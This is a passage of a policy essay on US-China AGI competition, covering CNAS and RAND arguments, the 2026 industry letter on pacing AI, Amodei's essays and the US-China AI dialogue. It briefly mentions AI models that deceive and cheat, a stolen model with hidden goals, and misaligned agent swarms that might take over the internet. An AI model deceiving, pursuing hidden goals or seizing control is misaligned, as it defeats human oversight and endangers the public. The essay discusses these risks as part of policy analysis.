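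If American agencies stole an AGI model, it might have hidden faults or goals they did not choose, and they would be under great pressure to use it at once. Scharre warned in 2021 about a similar situation with a less powerful system. An agency that prepares to steal a model should therefore also prepare to test it.

Yet the option of stealing could make the earlier stage safer. In most models of racing, developers cut corners because they fear losing. If each country expects to copy the winner's technology soon afterward, it has less reason to fear coming second and loses less by being careful. In the worked example, this would move the value of a rival's win from 0.3 toward 0.7, where two careful sides can trust each other. But the leader would respond by keeping its work secret, which would make it harder for each side to show that it is testing properly.

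In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) suggest a way to lower the stakes without theft or force. They think the danger comes from the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War, they want to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

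A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand or to deploy an untested system in response. Resilience is also easier to explain to Beijing than a plan for strikes, because it threatens nobody directly. The case for resilience would be weaker if the first AGI could quickly defeat every defense, but then a plan to steal the technology afterward would probably also be too late.

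### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman make the most direct attack on the idea of winning. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race a bad idea. A government has a reason to race if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if the governments involved are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman draw three consequences from the same assumptions:

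1. The side that is falling behind expects to end up at its rival's mercy, so it has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader before the project succeeds.
2. Both sides hurry because the prize is so large, which makes it more likely that the winner loses control of what it builds.
3. If the winner does keep control, a small group of people gains power that no court, legislature or electorate can easily check, so a democracy could win the race and stop being one.

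The argument is strongest against people who defend a race by pointing to how enormous the prize would be. A bigger prize gives the rival more reason to attack and would give the winner's government more power over its own citizens. Bauschard makes a similar point when he asks why Americans should assume they will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to overpower every other source of power.

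CNAS's best reply starts from *Superpowers and AGI*. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the first assumption fails. China would not have to attack to avoid defeat, because it could adopt the technology later, find other strengths or limit the damage. The competition would look more like industrialization, in which being early was a great advantage but no single invention decided the outcome. The United States could deny China chips, adopt AI quickly and test it carefully without entering an all-or-nothing race.

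This reply defends most of Scharre's 2021 program well, but it weakens the case for CNAS's most drastic suggestions. Bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country to delay AGI is hard to justify if AGI is one important technology among several. If AGI would be decisive enough to justify the bombing, Katzke and Futerman's warning about war applies in full.

CNAS could answer that nobody knows which of these is true, so a sensible government competes as if AGI will be manageable and plans in case it isn't. That is consistent, and governments often plan for wars they hope to avoid. But the plans for the worst case can affect the normal competition. If Beijing notices the preparations to strike and ignores the doubts about how much AGI matters, the contingency plan will shape the rivalry more than the main policy does.

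The reply also mostly doesn't address the third consequence. AI that falls well short of providing military dominance abroad could still give a company or government too much power at home. CNAS writers recognize this risk. Scharre warned in 2023 that power was concentrating in a few technology companies, and *Superpowers and AGI* recommends programs to maintain social cohesion. These concerns are reasons to regulate American developers, which a lead over China would not do.

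Katzke and Futerman say that both sides should prefer to cooperate, but they still need to address the possibility that a government may race because it expects the other to cheat. To trust each other, the two governments would need a way to check compliance that covers hidden computing centers and algorithms as well as public models. CNAS writers have reason to support competition until such checks exist, provided that the kind of competition they support doesn't make the checks impossible.

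In contrast, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: conditions in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security architecture stable enough for competitors to build those conditions. On this view, stability between Washington and Beijing is part of what makes safety work possible, rather than something that follows a secure American lead. Measures that increase the lead by destroying that stability could leave everyone worse off.

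### Disagreements among CNAS authors

Some of the apparent contradictions come from different authors. The strongest claim for winning appears in *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world*, a commentary on CNAS's website. *Superpowers and AGI* rejects that kind of certainty. A commentary that CNAS reposted from The Dispatch (2025) falls between the two. It describes proposals ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military strikes against anyone who tries to build it, and advises starting from humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

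Scharre and Remler both object to talk of an AI race. Scharre fears it will make governments hurry, while Remler thinks it directs attention to which country is ahead and away from what Chinese models can already do. An official who took only Scharre's advice might speak more calmly about China, while one who took only Remler's might speak about it more often and in more alarming terms. Both want better testing, though for different reasons.

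Remler might still disagree with Scanlon and Egan about which models to test first. Remler wants the Commerce Department to assess each new Chinese model within three days. Scanlon and Egan, writing a month later, want more government oversight of powerful models that American companies use internally. Both jobs would fall largely to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Without the larger budget that Scanlon and Egan propose, testers working on a Chinese release would be unavailable to test unreleased American models.

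## Proposals to slow AI and talks with China in 2026

Scharre and some of his CNAS colleagues hope that governments will cooperate if they speak openly about common dangers. The second half of 2026 partly tested that hope. More than a thousand AI company employees, the head of Anthropic and China's president all publicly called for keeping AI under control. By early December, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American side, keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement.

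### The July letter

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and decided to build a relationship of "strategic stability", as Xi later described it in Yicai's *Xi Jinping Holds Talks with US President Trump* (2026). Over the summer, people who were building AI pushed to slow it down.

On July 28, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work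 on the technical methods and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

A CNN report, carried by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the statement as urging the government to slow AI development. The signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down if it became necessary. That made the statement easier to sign, since someone who wanted development to continue at full speed in July could still want the option of slowing it later.

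The signatories also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the mechanism Scharre described, and the signatories work under it, so their statement is better evidence than the spending figures that Scanlon and Egan relied on in the same month. But the statement gives no example of a company skipping a test because of the pressure.

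Chinese readers heard about the letter within a day. Huxiu's *1,100 in Silicon Valley Sign a Statement* (2026) explained that no company wants to slow down first and lose its advantage, and that regulation would raise the cost of entering the field and help the biggest companies keep their position. It accepted, though, that the signatories were describing a real risk. None of the seven employers it names is from China, so the letter is not evidence that Chinese developers want to be able to slow down.

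### Amodei's essay and the September commitments

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

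Amodei had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He does not want to halt training, but he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

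1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

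Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but their presence does not slow it down. Amodei's model is the supervisor who works inside a bank, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that every company has to join would benefit the leader. This is a fair reason to distrust rules written by Anthropic, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown, because an outside body could set the limits.

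In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. He now proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

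Some critics doubt that careful work at a slower pace would be enough. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained on December 2 that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He also reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that OpenAI wants to pace AI development. If alignment needs discoveries that nobody can schedule, as Scanlon and Egan think, those discoveries may not come within a year or two.

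### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI within trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. He told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths rather than guard against the other. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it.

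At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list of results, published in Shenzhen News's *China and the US Reach Eight Points of Consensus* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

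On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be close to what Scharre had asked for in 2021. But the dialogue came with no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

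On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

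| Result | Date in 2026 | What was still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September 25 | What a round of talks is supposed to produce |
| Channel for incidents | September 25 | Who staffs it, which incidents count, what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent on November 10 | How much either side will show |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 19 | What they are |
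| Humans involved in military decisions | November 19, according to Bessent | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The gaps in the incident channel matter most, because it is the only result designed for an emergency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks over the summer before understanding them. A government that learned of such an incident late, or was unsure whether it was serious enough to report, could tell its rival little in time.

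### The pledge on military decisions

The pledge on human involvement comes closest to Scharre's original concern. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version covers much more. He described its scope in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second, narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target during an operation that a general had approved. In Xinhua's more general account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

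Both versions address the danger that machines will take over decisions, but do little about poor testing. An officer who has seconds to approve a target proposed by an untested system would still count as human involvement. The pledge would also be very hard to verify, since a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

Bessent said the pledge has "nothing to do with competition", but Scharre's argument about an arms race in speed suggests that it does, because each side will be tempted to take humans out of its decisions if the other does, especially in a crisis.

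### Slow down, talk or keep racing

Amodei and the signatories of the July letter want governments and companies to be able to slow down together. Bessent wants to share safety practices while American companies keep their lead, which he calls the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. NIPP, the hawkish think tank quoted earlier, takes the harder view that even cooperation may help China. It suspects that Beijing wants to slow everyone else down while speeding up its own work.

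These views overlap. Amodei wants to slow AI development and supports export controls because he fears a Chinese lead. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. Amodei thinks a catastrophe could be months away, and someone who believes that should accept some risk of Chinese cheating to avoid it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). To someone who thinks the danger is small, a slowdown has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Xi and Bessent speak of shared risks, but Trump has been inconsistent, so it is not quite true that both governments call the race dangerous.

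Chinese officials and commentators welcomed the talks. The government called them an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, came closest to calling for pacing AI. He said on state radio that the two countries have the ability and responsibility to manage its "pace and direction", according to China Media Group's *US-China Consensus Enriches Relations* (2026), but he did not propose a limit.

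*Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI Worldwide* (2026), a commentary from the state-run China Economic Net republished by Qianlong, proposed joint risk assessment and emergency planning. It also criticized technology barriers, which it said raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. Xi's remark about guarding against each other makes the same point. Beijing presents safety cooperation and access to technology as parts of one relationship, while Washington wants to cooperate on safety and keep restricting chips. State media show what Beijing wants others to hear, but they reveal little about whether a Chinese company would accept a limit on its own training.

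The CNAS reports and essays of mid-2026 are closest to Bessent's position, combining diplomacy and better testing with a lasting American lead. Scanlon and Egan, both on the CNAS staff, come nearest to supporting pacing. Their proposal for antitrust guidance addresses part of the legal problem with Amodei's second step, since competitors who agree to limit their progress could be accused of forming a cartel. But they asked for companies to be able to cooperate on alignment research, which companies can do without delaying their next models.

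### What an agreement to slow down would need

Two rivals can rely on a promise to slow AI development only if they have a shared trigger for slowing down, something each can observe about the other, and a response if one cheats.

Companies also have their own triggers. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on Astra once it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. The July letter and Amodei's speed limit suggest another possible trigger, the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. This threshold is probably more important but is hard to define. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code may still depend on a few people to choose the experiments, and only insiders can tell how much those people contribute. The two governments have not announced any shared trigger, even for reporting an incident.

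Outside observers can see large data centers and measure their electricity use, so they might be able to check a limit on very large training runs. But developers can also do more with the same chips by improving their algorithms, which outsiders cannot see, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verification. An agreement with China would require each government to trust evaluators inside the other's companies. China would hesitate to admit an American group, and the US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors watch Anthropic train a model. China's security assessments offer little help, because they exempt systems that a company has not released to the public.

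The monitoring must be good enough to catch a cheater before it gains too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is eight months ahead and both sides agree to work at half speed. If China secretly continues at full speed and the United States finds out after six months, China has made six months of progress instead of three, and the American lead has shrunk to five months. If the United States cheats for six months instead, its lead grows to 11 months.

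If the other side cheats on an agreement to slow AI, the country in the lead can survive it more easily than the country behind. An American lead would therefore make an agreement safer for Washington, which is one reason to follow CNAS's advice to stay ahead. But Beijing would want something in return for accepting the larger risk.

If AI sped up its own development in this example, doubling the Chinese cheater's pace after three months, the cheater would make nine months of progress in six and cut the American lead to two months. This acceleration is Amodei's reason for wanting a slowdown, but it would also make an agreement harder to keep because inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat. It would be easier to agree on a limit before research is largely automated than after.

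The simplest response to cheating is for the other side to return to full speed. Both sides can already do that, and the threat deters cheating if each prefers a mutual slowdown to a race. Washington could also use chip sales, by relaxing its existing controls and restoring them if China cheated. Bessent's remarks suggest that this offer is losing some of its value. He said China was ordering few H200s, the best American chips it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own. But he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so Beijing might still value more advanced American chips highly.

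The November restrictions could also make monitoring harder. When a Chinese company rents computing power in an overseas data center, the owner knows roughly how much it uses. If the company moves the work to domestic chips, that information stays in China. The restrictions may be worth it for the lead they preserve, but they remove one of the few ways an outsider could have checked whether a promise was being kept.

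### Did naming the danger help?

The timing is consistent with CNAS writers' hope. Warnings from inside the industry grew from July to September, and at the end of September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel. But relations were improving generally, and the talks covered tariffs as well as AI. The governments might have added an easy agreement on AI to a friendly summit even if nobody had published a letter. Trump agreed to the channel while publicly playing down the danger, so this much cooperation did not require a shared view of the risk.

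The agreements of 2026 were not the costly signals that Scharre values. An incident channel does not delay a model's development, and the dialogue left each side free to develop whatever it liked. Washington's costliest signal in November was its new chip restrictions, which showed Beijing that the competition would continue.

Talking about danger also doesn't show a government how likely the other side is to be careful, which was what it most needed to know in the worked example with moderately hostile rivals. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, American officials learn little about whether a Chinese lab tests its models properly. They could learn more if the two sides exchanged testing methods, particularly if each side showed results from its own models and admitted some failures. Even that would not be enough between more hostile rivals.

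Trump and Xi are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they agree there on which incidents each side must report, the two governments will have their first shared rule for when to use the channel. Each would have to tell the other when one of its own systems had gone wrong, though this would fall well short of an agreement to slow down.
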